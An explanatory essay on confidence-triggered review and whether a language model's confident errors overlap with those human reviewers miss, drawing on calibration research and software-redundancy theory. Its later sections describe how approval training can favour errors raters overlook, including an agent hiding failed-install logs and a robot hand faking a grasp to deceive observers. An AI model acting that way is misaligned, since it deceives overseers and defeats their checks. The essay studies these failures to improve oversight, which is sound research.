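# Do the errors a model fails to flag coincide with the errors human reviewers miss?

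## Confidence-triggered review and the errors it leaves behind

Confidence-triggered review divides work between a machine-learning model and the people who check its output. The system attaches to each output a confidence signal, meaning any number taken from the model that is meant to show how likely the output is to be correct. A person checks the output if the number falls below a threshold, and otherwise the system uses it unchecked. Machine-learning researchers study close relatives of this rule under the names selective prediction (the model withholds some answers) and learning to defer (the withheld answers go to a person). The rule is appealing because people have fewer outputs to review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes it as a gate between a language model's answers and the actions that follow from them, and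 points out that a system in which people review every answer can go no faster than its reviewers.

Suppose a company asks a language model for a function that calculates when a yearly subscription expires. The function adds one to the year and keeps the day and month the same. This works for every start date except 29 February, for which it produces a date that does not exist. The model reports 95% confidence, and the company reviews only outputs below an 80% threshold, so nobody checks the function. The bug is an unflagged error, meaning a wrong output whose confidence is above the threshold. The function is short and looks sensible, so a reviewer might have approved it too. In that case the bug is also a missed error, and an error that is both unflagged and missed is a shared miss. Because nobody reviewed the function, there is no record of whether a reviewer would have caught the bug.

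Something very close to this happens with real coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three frontier models of early 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of multi-file changes to existing software. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each patch and estimated the probability that it worked. They intended the estimates for the rule above, which sends patches with low estimates to human reviewers and accepts those with high estimates automatically. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. An agent that had seen only the task put the chance of success at 45%, while an agent that had read the finished patch put it at 82%. The patch failed, and an 80% threshold would have let it through. Across all the models and prompting methods, 62% of the estimates on failing tasks were 70%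 or higher.

### Where the number comes from

Different signals let different errors through, so it matters how the system obtains its number.

The simplest signal is stated confidence, a percentage that the model gives when prompted. This works with any model, but the answers depend heavily on the wording of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested three formats on five small Qwen2.5 models and found rank correlations between the formats of −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 percentages, 13,121 were 90 or higher. In more than a quarter of those cases, the same model skipped the question when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two.

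Token probability comes out of the generation process itself. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a probability given the text before it. The average log-probability over the $T$ tokens of an answer,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

is closer to zero the more predictable the answer was. It measures the phrasing along with the content, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" get different scores. It also depends on which tokens one counts. Alves and Vermeersch report an AUROC (the chance that a signal ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.80 when they averaged over the answer alone, and 0.64 when they averaged over everything the model had generated.

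A model can also judge its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability of "True", which they call P(True). This measure improved when the prompt also contained other answers sampled from the same model. The method's weakness is a bias towards yes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Google's Gemma model endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

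Sample inconsistency is disagreement among several answers from the same model to the same question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers and clustered together those that entailed each other. The simpler version of their measure is the entropy over clusters, $H=-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$. Ten answers with one meaning give $H=0$, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True). However, $H$ is also zero when the model repeats the same wrong answer ten times, so the measure misses these self-consistent errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probability could in principle still be low for such an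 answer.

Probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Alves and Vermeersch trained one with 2,305 parameters to predict, from the last hidden state after the answer, whether a 2-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.88, the best in their comparison, and 0.83 on six datasets it was not trained on. The comparison excluded sampling methods because they take too much compute. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead learn to predict semantic entropy, which avoids repeated sampling, but they presumably still miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

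These signals are not interchangeable. Ghosh and colleagues found a pooled correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and their probes, although the probes predicted disagreement among samples, not correctness. The set of errors a model fails to flag therefore depends on the signal and threshold used.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if its values match how often outputs are correct, so that outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if correct outputs tend to get higher values than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A signal can be calibrated but barely discriminate.

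Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 800 of them right, and reviewers check any output with confidence below 80%. A signal that assigns 80% to every output is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and all 200 errors go unreviewed. A second signal assigns 90% to 800 outputs, of which 720 are right, and 40% to the other 200, of which 80 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.75. Reviewers now check 200 outputs and 120 of those are wrong, so their time appears well spent, but they never see the other 80 errors, two in every five. The subscription function could easily be an error of this kind, since one in twenty outputs at 95% confidence is wrong even when that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

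Real signals show the same split between calibration and ranking. In Alves and Vermeersch's data, stated confidence had a low average calibration error (0.07), but no threshold on it produced a group of answers that was 90% accurate. Their probe had a calibration error of 0.22, which a standard rescaling cut to 0.006. Because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, it can't fix a signal that ranks them badly. With the gate set for 95% accuracy, the probe let 62.1% of answers through. Errors among these made up about 3% of all answers. Since 19% of all answers were wrong, about one error in six went unflagged. Nearly all of the answers it let through came from a single task, finding the answer to a question in a supplied passage. On the six unfamiliar datasets, only 20.7% of answers could go through at the same accuracy.

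Coding agents do much worse than that probe. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' stated confidence exceeds their success rates, and recommends using it to rank outputs but not as a probability without recalibration. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, even the ranking was poor. Agents that had read the patch scored AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, with wide error bars because there were only 100 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average and achieved 35%. Rescaling reduced its calibration error to 0.01, but its confidence still barely distinguished successes from failures.

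### What reviewers accept

Human error enters before the review stage, because human judgments usually help train the model. Approval training teaches a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a reward model imitating them, approve of. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare outputs written for the same prompt and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Unless someone adds a separate check for accuracy, this process rewards a wrong output as much as a right one if raters like both equally. For this reason, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback can reward work that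 is good only on the surface. RLHF can also distort a model's confidence signals. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked miscalibrated after RLHF, though a single adjustment to the sampling temperature, which rescales the output probabilities, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

A missed error is a wrong output that a given reviewer, with given time and tools, would accept if shown it. An engineer with a free afternoon and a test suite will probably try 29 February, but a rater with three minutes and only the code on the screen probably won't. Saying that "humans" miss the leap-day bug therefore makes sense only if we specify which humans and under what conditions.

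Jain and colleagues' study gives an idea of how much the conditions matter. They recruited 475 people from an online pool, selected for general competence but not for fact-checking, and had them use web search to check the accuracy of sentences from Google's Gemini. The raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. Single ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, while a majority vote among the several people who rated each sentence was correct 80.6% of the time, so some errors get past one rater but not a small group. Both figures are also lowered by true sentences that raters rejected, so neither gives the reviewer false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct). The study scored everyone against ground-truth labels from more careful human raters, so a falsehood that fooled those raters too would count as true.

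### Unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) borrowed Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases where a predictive model is confident and wrong, and used "known unknowns" for cases where its confidence is low. Its example was a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Such pages were so rare that the paper estimated a person would have to inspect around 20,000 random pages to find one that a fairly accurate classifier had wrongly passed. The usual shortcut was to have people label the cases with the lowest confidence, but the paper said such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look" for unknown unknowns. Confidence-triggered review also directs people to the low-confidence cases.

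Their alternative was to pay people to find failures, with a bonus that grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Of the pages that workers submitted as hate speech failures, 27% were real errors, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) later automated part of the search with an algorithm that divides the inputs into groups and concentrates on those where confident errors appear. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) announced a public contest to find such errors in image classifiers.

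Untrained workers found these errors easily, so people certainly catch some of the errors that models fail to flag. The results don't show how many others people would miss, because neither the 2011 study nor Aroyo and Paritosh's contest could count an error that people would also have made. The study counted an error only if trusted human judges disagreed with the classifier, and the contest explicitly sought images that people can reliably interpret.

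### Which errors have to coincide

The question here is whether a model's confident errors are the ones people accept. People who write about human and machine error often confuse this with whether models and people find the same items hard, or whether they get the same items wrong.

There is decent evidence that items that are hard for a model also tend to be hard for people. Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker and used agreement among 50 sampled verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the fact-checker's accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 87.7% on the full set of 1,918. The accuracy of people's majority vote fell less, from 80.6% to 71.3%, and giving people those 280 sentences raised combined accuracy to 89.3%. These results don't settle whether the errors coincide, because a model and a reviewer who are each wrong on 30 of the same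 100 hard items might have all 30 errors in common, or none.

Even if a model and human reviewers make some of the same errors, the model's confident errors may not be among them. Most of the shared errors could be on low-confidence items, which the rule already flags for human review, even though the reviewer may well miss them. Only high-confidence errors go unflagged. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the fact-checker gave about 125 wrong verdicts on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was high, but the accuracy figures don't show how many of those 125 the human raters also got wrong.

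Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, examine confident errors more directly. They took 3,019 high-confidence answers from Apple's small on-device language model and trained a classifier to separate right from wrong using fifteen features visible to users, such as length, hedging and readability. Its AUROC was 0.55, which suggests that these features give a reader almost no help in spotting errors. But the test involved no human readers, and someone who knows the subject or looks it up can judge an answer by more than these features.

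Overlap is how much more often a model and its human reviewers miss the same errors than they would if their misses were independent. One view is that overlap is large, because training on human approval favours errors that raters miss and because models learn human misconceptions from human writing. The opposing view is that models and people mostly fail on different items, and that tests and other checks catch many of the errors that both would miss.

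## What overlap changes and what it does not

If reviewers would miss most of the errors that a model fails to flag, confidence-triggered review would catch nearly as many errors as a review of everything. But those reviewers would also be poor judges of how many errors the model leaves unflagged.

### One hundred errors

A wrong output falls into one of four cells, because the model either flags it or doesn't, and a reviewer who saw it would either catch it or miss it. Let $m$ be the share of errors that go unflagged, $h_U$ the reviewer's miss rate on unflagged errors, and $h_F$ the miss rate on flagged ones. Confidence-triggered review leaves every unflagged error, plus the flagged errors that the reviewer misses:

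$$m+(1-m)h_F.$$

Full review, in which the reviewer checks every output, leaves

$$m\,h_U+(1-m)h_F,$$

which is simply the reviewer's overall miss rate. The gap between the two is $m(1-h_U)$, the unflagged errors that the reviewer would have caught. These formulas ignore false alarms (correct outputs that the reviewer rejects). They also assume that the reviewer is equally careful under both rules, although someone who has to check everything may well have less time for each output.

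Suppose a model makes 100 errors and leaves 40 of them unflagged, and a reviewer who saw all 100 would miss 50. These totals don't determine how many errors both the model and the reviewer miss. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses half of the unflagged errors and half of the flagged ones. If their misses overlap strongly, the reviewer might miss 90% of the unflagged errors and about 23% of the flagged ones. If the reviewer is instead good at catching the errors the model fails to flag, the reviewer might miss 10% of the unflagged errors and about 77% of the flagged ones.

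| | Independence | Strong overlap | Reverse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, reviewer would miss (shared misses) | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| Unflagged, reviewer would catch | 20 | 4 | 36 |
| Flagged, reviewer misses | 30 | 14 | 46 |
| Flagged, reviewer catches | 30 | 46 | 14 |
| **Errors left by confidence-triggered review** | 70 | 54 | 86 |
| **Errors left by full review** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An error survives confidence-triggered review if the model fails to flag it, reviewers would miss it, or both. The number of surviving errors is therefore 40 + 50 minus the number of shared misses. With those two totals fixed, more overlap means fewer surviving errors.

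Suppose the 100 errors are among 1,000 outputs, of which the model flags 200. Moving to full review means checking another 800 outputs. If the model's and the reviewers' misses are independent, this catches 20 more errors, or one for every 40 outputs checked. If they overlap strongly, it catches 4, or one for every 200. In the second case, a company would be right not to pay these reviewers to check everything.

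Confidence-triggered review does worst when the model and the reviewer have opposite strengths, because it catches an error only if the signal flags it and the reviewer then spots it. A company could instead have reviewers check every output, and also hold back every flagged output until a stronger test settles it, even if the reviewer approved it. An error would then survive only if both checks missed it. Under this design, overlap lets more errors through, with 20 surviving under independence, 36 with strong overlap and 4 with opposite strengths.

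### What an audit finds

The company might ask its reviewers to audit the unflagged outputs to find out how many errors the rule lets through. Of these 800 outputs, 40 are wrong, so the true error rate is 5%. If the reviewers audit all 800, they find 20 errors under independence, which the company takes as an error rate of 2.5%. With strong overlap they find only 4, which it takes as 0.5%. If they audit a random sample of 200, the chance that they find no errors is about 0.3% under independence and nearly one in three with strong overlap.

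When overlap is strong, the audit also makes the confidence signal look better than it is. The reviewers can find 50 of the 100 errors in all three cases. With strong overlap, the model flagged 46 of those 50, so it seems to flag 92% of its errors when it actually flags 60%. Under independence it flagged 30 of the 50, which gives the correct 60%. In the reverse case it flagged only 14, so it seems to flag 28%. Any evaluation of a confidence signal has this problem if its labels come from the reviewers whose misses are in question. Simple capture-recapture estimates, which infer the number of hidden errors from what two checkers find, also assume independence. The remedy is to audit with a stronger check than the ordinary review, for example by the engineer with a test suite who would try 29 February.

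People may also trust an output too much when it has passed both checks. If the reviewer approves every correct output and overlap is strong, 796 outputs are both unflagged and approved, and 36 of them (4.5%) are wrong. Someone who assumed independence would expect 20 errors in 780 outputs, or 2.6%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a similar mistake, called correlation neglect. A person combines what they know with an AI recommendation and treats the two as independent, even though both draw on some of the same evidence. The person counts the shared evidence twice, and a weak but informative recommendation can then make their decisions worse. The paper defines overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows, which differs from overlap between errors. But a manager who treats model confidence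 and human approval as independent assurances makes the same kind of mistake.

### Why misses coincide without a common cause

Misses can overlap even if the model and the reviewer don't influence each other, as long as errors that are hard for one to catch tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy to spot and 50 are hard. The model flags all the easy errors but leaves 80% of the hard ones unflagged. The reviewer misses 10% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones. Within each group, the reviewer is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the model flagged it. The model therefore leaves 40 errors unflagged, the reviewer misses 5 + 45 = 50, and both miss 50 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36. These totals match the strong-overlap column of the table.

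More generally, let $\theta_A(i)$ be the probability that check $A$ misses error $i$, and $\theta_B(i)$ the same for check $B$. These are the difficulty functions of the two checks. If the checks are independent on each individual error, then for an error picked at random,

$$P(\text{both miss})=E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The first term is what independence predicts, and the covariance is positive if the same errors tend to be hard for both checks. In the example, the first term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the covariance is 0.16. A real confidence signal with a fixed threshold either flags a particular error or doesn't, so its $\theta$ is 0 or 1. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that the same kind of formula holds in that case.

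The result comes from research on safety-critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Related systems, such as the flap controls of the Airbus A310, compared just two versions. Part of the appeal was that if two versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, both fail on only one input in a million.

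*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separate teams don't guarantee independent failures. It defines the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose version would get it wrong. Two versions drawn from the same population of programmers have the same difficulty function, so the covariance of their difficulties is a variance, which can't be negative. The versions fail independently only if essentially every input is equally difficult.

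They compared this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both coins are tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. Small departures like this matter when a system has to be extremely reliable. In one hypothetical case, the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the system had to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if their failures were independent, but 17 were needed under their model. They made up the distribution of difficulty for this case because nobody had the data to estimate it.

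Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

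The students had not copied each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Others recognised only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that compilers and tests may catch one-off faults more easily and leave the common ones behind. They warned that the result might not extend beyond this small application.

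Extra versions still improved reliability even though their failures were dependent. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs into voting groups of three, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

A confidence signal and a human reviewer work in different ways, so their difficulty functions need not match. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions written by different methods. In their version of the formula above, the covariance between the two difficulty functions replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative if cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and then both fail together less often than independence predicts.

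Littlewood, Popov and colleagues then applied the theory to people looking for faults in a single program, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000). They used data from 27 students who read code and 36 who ran tests, on two simulated railway-signalling programs with eight planted faults each. One fault got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers. From the miss rate on each fault, they calculated that a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9% of the faults in the first program, compared with 19.4% if their misses were independent. In the second program the figures were 17.9% and 21.7%, so the misses overlapped slightly less than chance would predict. Two code readers would both miss 23.5% of the faults in the first program, compared with about 17% under independence. With only eight faults per program, the small differences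 could easily be noise. But the study shows that errors that are hard for one kind of checker to find can be easier for another.

A second reviewer of the same kind therefore helps less than an independent one would. In the example with easy and hard errors, one reviewer misses 50 errors, and a second similar reviewer would miss 41 of those, compared with 25 if their misses were independent. A different kind of check, such as running the code, could catch many more of the errors the first reviewer missed.

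Difficulty also makes it hard to tell whether training on human approval causes a model to miss the same errors as human reviewers, because a model without that training could miss the same hard-to-spot errors. To isolate the effect of the training, researchers would need to compare the overlap before and after it.

### When combining judgments can't help

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer's decision on a flagged output is final. A more flexible system could collect an answer and a confidence rating from both the reviewer and the model, and use the ratings to choose between the answers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) claims that such a system can't outperform the better of the two if their errors are too strongly correlated.

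When the model and the human reviewer are both wrong, no rule that picks one of their answers can be right. If each is 80% accurate and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is $0.04+0.16\rho$. A rule that always picked correctly when they disagreed would therefore be 96% accurate if $\rho=0$, but only 83.2% accurate if $\rho=0.8$. Correlated errors reduce the possible gain from combining the two, but this limit alone rules out any gain only if they are wrong on all the same items.

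Guo and colleagues prove that complementarity (a combination more accurate than either member alone) is possible if and only if the error correlation is below a threshold $\rho^*$. Above it, no confidence-based rule beats the better member. They explain that when errors are strongly correlated, disagreements mostly arise where both members have low confidence, so confidence is little help in deciding which is right.

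The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that each item has two possible answers, that the person and the model both answer every item, and that their confidence comes from normal distributions with equal variance. The paper gives $\rho^*\approx a$ when both have the same accuracy $a$, near 50%. The formula fails outside that range, giving a threshold of 3.2 at 80% accuracy, although no correlation can exceed 1. The discussion of high accuracy is also inconsistent, with a threshold of 0.8 at 80% accuracy but a required correlation near zero for nearly perfect members. The proofs are only sketches, so the exact threshold deserves little weight.

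The paper's data fit the general idea. On an image-labelling task with 16 categories, combining answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2% in the 2,153 human-model pairs below the threshold. In the 1,847 pairs above it, the gain was 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. (It is unclear how the paper arrived at 4,000 pairs, since 145 participants and 20 models can form only 2,900 distinct pairs.) Guo and colleagues suggest that most human-AI pairs are above the threshold and that this explains why so few studies find complementarity, but more than half of the pairs in their own data were below it.

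It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to confidence-triggered review of language models. Guo and colleagues say it covers learned rules for passing decisions to a person, but their correlation is between the errors in two sets of answers. A shared miss depends instead on the model's confidence and on whether a reviewer accepts the model's answer. They also say that overconfident models trained with RLHF violate their calibration assumption. The theorem doesn't cover discussions in which people and models come up with new answers, either. If a reviewer runs a test and gets information that neither the reviewer nor the model had, the limit no longer applies.

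### Whether shared misses do more harm

Strong overlap alone does not show that a system fails exactly where it matters. In the running example, strong overlap reduced the errors left by confidence-triggered review from 70 to 54. To support that conclusion, we would also need to show that overlap comes with a rise in the total number of misses or that shared misses do more harm than other errors.

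The share of errors that confidence-triggered review leaves, $m+(1-m)h_F$, doesn't depend on $h_U$. Suppose a model fails to flag 40 of 100 errors and reviewers miss half of the flagged ones. If training makes the unflagged errors more convincing, so that $h_U$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, confidence-triggered review still leaves 70 errors. But full review leaves 66 instead of 50, and an audit finds 4 unflagged errors instead of 20. Confidence-triggered review does worse only if the model flags fewer of its errors or reviewers miss more of the flagged ones. If the unflagged share also rose from 40% to 60%, confidence-triggered review would leave 80 errors.

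Overlap and the number of errors can move in opposite directions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A team could therefore see more overlap simply because it fixed the errors that were easy for one version and hard for another.

Under confidence-triggered review, stronger overlap increases total harm only if a shared miss does more than twice as much harm as any other surviving error. Suppose each shared miss does $w$ times as much harm. Independence leaves 20 shared misses and 50 other errors, for a total harm of $20w+50$. Strong overlap leaves 36 and 18, for a total of $36w+18$, which is larger only if $w$ is greater than 2. The threshold is the same for any number of errors, because each additional shared miss replaces two other surviving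 errors, one that the model didn't flag and one that the reviewer missed. Under full review, overlap doesn't change the number of surviving errors, so it increases the harm whenever $w$ is greater than 1.

Whether real shared misses are that harmful is an empirical question. For software, Littlewood and colleagues approach it by weighting each fault by how often it causes the program to fail. The covariance formula still applies, but to the share of failures that get past both checks. Two checks might overlap little when every fault counts equally and a lot when faults that cause frequent failures count for more, or the reverse.

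Some evidence suggests that the software faults everyone misses cause relatively few failures. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so programmers usually remove them first. In a set of IBM systems that Littlewood and colleagues cite, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Knight and Leveson described the faults their programs shared as "far more obscure" than the others. The two shared faults they describe in detail caused between 37 and 231 failures per affected version in a million tests, while the two unshared faults caused 607 and 1,297. They chose these four out of 45 as illustrations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

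A fault that rarely causes a failure can still be very harmful. The leap-day bug affects about one start date in 1,461, and the company would probably only have to apologize for it, but an equally rare fault in a missile launcher could kill people. Knight and Leveson counted any discrepancy in a version's 241 results as a failure, whatever its consequences, so their failure counts don't measure how harmful a fault is. The argument from frequency also applies mainly to programs that run many times. If a model gives the wrong dose for a patient, the first use of that answer may do all the harm.

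## The case that training on human approval makes the misses overlap

Errors that are hard for everyone can make a model and its reviewers miss the same things without any help from training. Approval training could add to this, because the raters who shape the model tend to have the same blind spots as the people who later review its output. Raters who don't think of leap years will approve the subscription function that breaks on 29 February, so training makes functions like it more likely. If the function crashed on every date, they would reject it, and training would make it rarer. The full argument goes like this:

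1. Raters penalise only the errors they notice.
2. Training removes what raters penalise.
3. So the errors that survive training are ones that raters accept.
4. A confidence signal learned from the same ratings tracks approval, not correctness.
5. So the surviving errors also get high confidence, and the model doesn't flag them.

Several alignment researchers have argued for the claims about what raters accept. The claim about the confidence signal is mostly an extension of their work, and there is much less evidence for it.

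### Where the argument comes from

Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for goals they can't. He contrasted persuading someone, which is easy to measure, with helping them work out what is true, which isn't. He drew the same contrast between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. He was writing about society as a whole and didn't discuss confidence signals, but a rating is a quick measurement because it records whether an answer convinced the rater.

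Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, compared RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF likewise fixes some problems but makes the rest harder to see, so engineers can't find and fix them. People systematically overlook some problems, and selecting on their feedback favours those problems even when the model is weak. His example is a simulated robot hand that learned to hold itself in front of a ball so that it looked to a human observer as if it had grasped the ball.

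A commenter objected that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that Wentworth had largely assumed the fixes couldn't be enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the problems people notice anyway, so alignment researchers gain little by working on RLHF. That may be right, but it doesn't establish what share of problems RLHF hides rather than fixes.

### Filtering and persuasion

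Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Raters catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, so they miss 50 in total. Training then replaces every output they caught with a correct one, which leaves 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. If later reviewers have the same catch rates as the raters, they will miss 2 of the obvious errors and 32 of the subtle ones, or 34 out of 50. The miss rate rises from 50% to 68%, but the number of missed errors falls from 50 to 34.

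This is filtering. It changes the mix of errors and doesn't make any single error more convincing. If $h$ is the chance that people miss a given error, the miss rate after one round of filtering is

$$\frac{E[h^2]}{E[h]}=E[h]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{E[h]},$$

which here is 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. The variance appears for the same reason as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of redundant software, because rating and reviewing are two checks of the same kind. If every error were equally hard to spot, filtering would reduce the number of errors and leave the miss rate alone.

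Training could also teach the model to satisfy raters by persuading them. Suppose it replaces each of the 50 wrong outputs they caught with a subtly wrong one. There are still 100 errors, but 90 are now subtle. Reviewers miss 72 of those and 2 of the other 10, for a total of 74.

| | Before training | After filtering | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Reviewers would catch | 50 | 16 | 26 |
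| Reviewers would miss | 50 | 34 | 74 |
| Miss rate | 50% | 68% | 74% |

Raters see fewer errors in both cases, so their ratings can't distinguish between them. Even with pure filtering, the number of errors people can see falls by 68%, while the total number falls by only half. A company that judged the model by the errors its reviewers found would therefore overestimate the improvement. This part of Wentworth's argument holds despite the commenter's objection.

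Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors without their misses overlapping more with the model's. If the confidence signal flags 60% of errors of every kind, the two sets of misses are independent, however many errors the reviewers miss. The result is different if the signal already tracks approval and leaves 20% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones unflagged. Before filtering, 34 of the 100 errors get past both the signal and the reviewers, compared with 25 if the misses were independent. After filtering, 26 of the remaining 50 do, compared with about 23. Filtering therefore raises the share of errors that get past both checks from 34% to 52%, but reduces the overlap beyond chance, because the remaining errors are more alike. To increase that overlap, approval training has to change the signal or the errors themselves.

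### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can miss an error because they never saw the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its main example, an agent's task is to install graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA, and raters read the log. The agent can add code that discards error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure. Training favours hiding the failure if the rater thinks the agent is unlikely to do so.

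In general, a sequence of events $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the rater sees only an observation $O(s)$ and forms a belief $B$ about what happened. The rater therefore scores the sequence at

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=E_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big].$$

Standard RLHF then trains the agent to maximise the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the average of $G$. Lang and colleagues define two ways this goes wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the agent's work by more than they would overestimate a reference agent's, and the agent scores higher as a result. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the agent's work by less than they would underestimate the reference agent's, but its true performance is worse. An agent overjustifies if, for example, it fills the log with details nobody wants just to prove that an installation succeeded.

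"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the ratings and the true values favour different behaviour, an agent that is optimal by the ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to one that is truly optimal. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that rating data is unlimited, that training finds the best behaviour according to that data, and that raters choose between outputs with probabilities that follow a standard formula.

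Only deceptive inflation produces missed errors. In overjustification, the agent wastes effort to stop raters from rejecting good work, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that people will miss more. The result also depends on how suspicious the raters are, because an agent no longer benefits from hiding failures if raters think an empty log probably means a hidden failure. In one simulation, though, a rater who assigned a 90% probability to a hidden failure still led the agent to a suboptimal choice, which counted as overjustification. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the training procedure, the agent behaved optimally in three of four toy cases where standard RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. To use this method on a real system, developers would first have to find out what their raters believe.

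The theory gives a good reason to expect human raters to miss errors, but a weaker reason to expect the AI model to leave the same errors unflagged. In the theory, the agent observes everything, including the failed installation, so a confidence signal that reflected its observations would flag the error that the rater couldn't see.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it may be hard to get a model to report what it knows. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the camera, so the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People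 train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer.

At least two reporters would score well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. They agree whenever the person is right. If a person labels a case wrongly, the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't, so the simulator scores better in training. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains without them. With perfect labels, the two reporters have identical training scores, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

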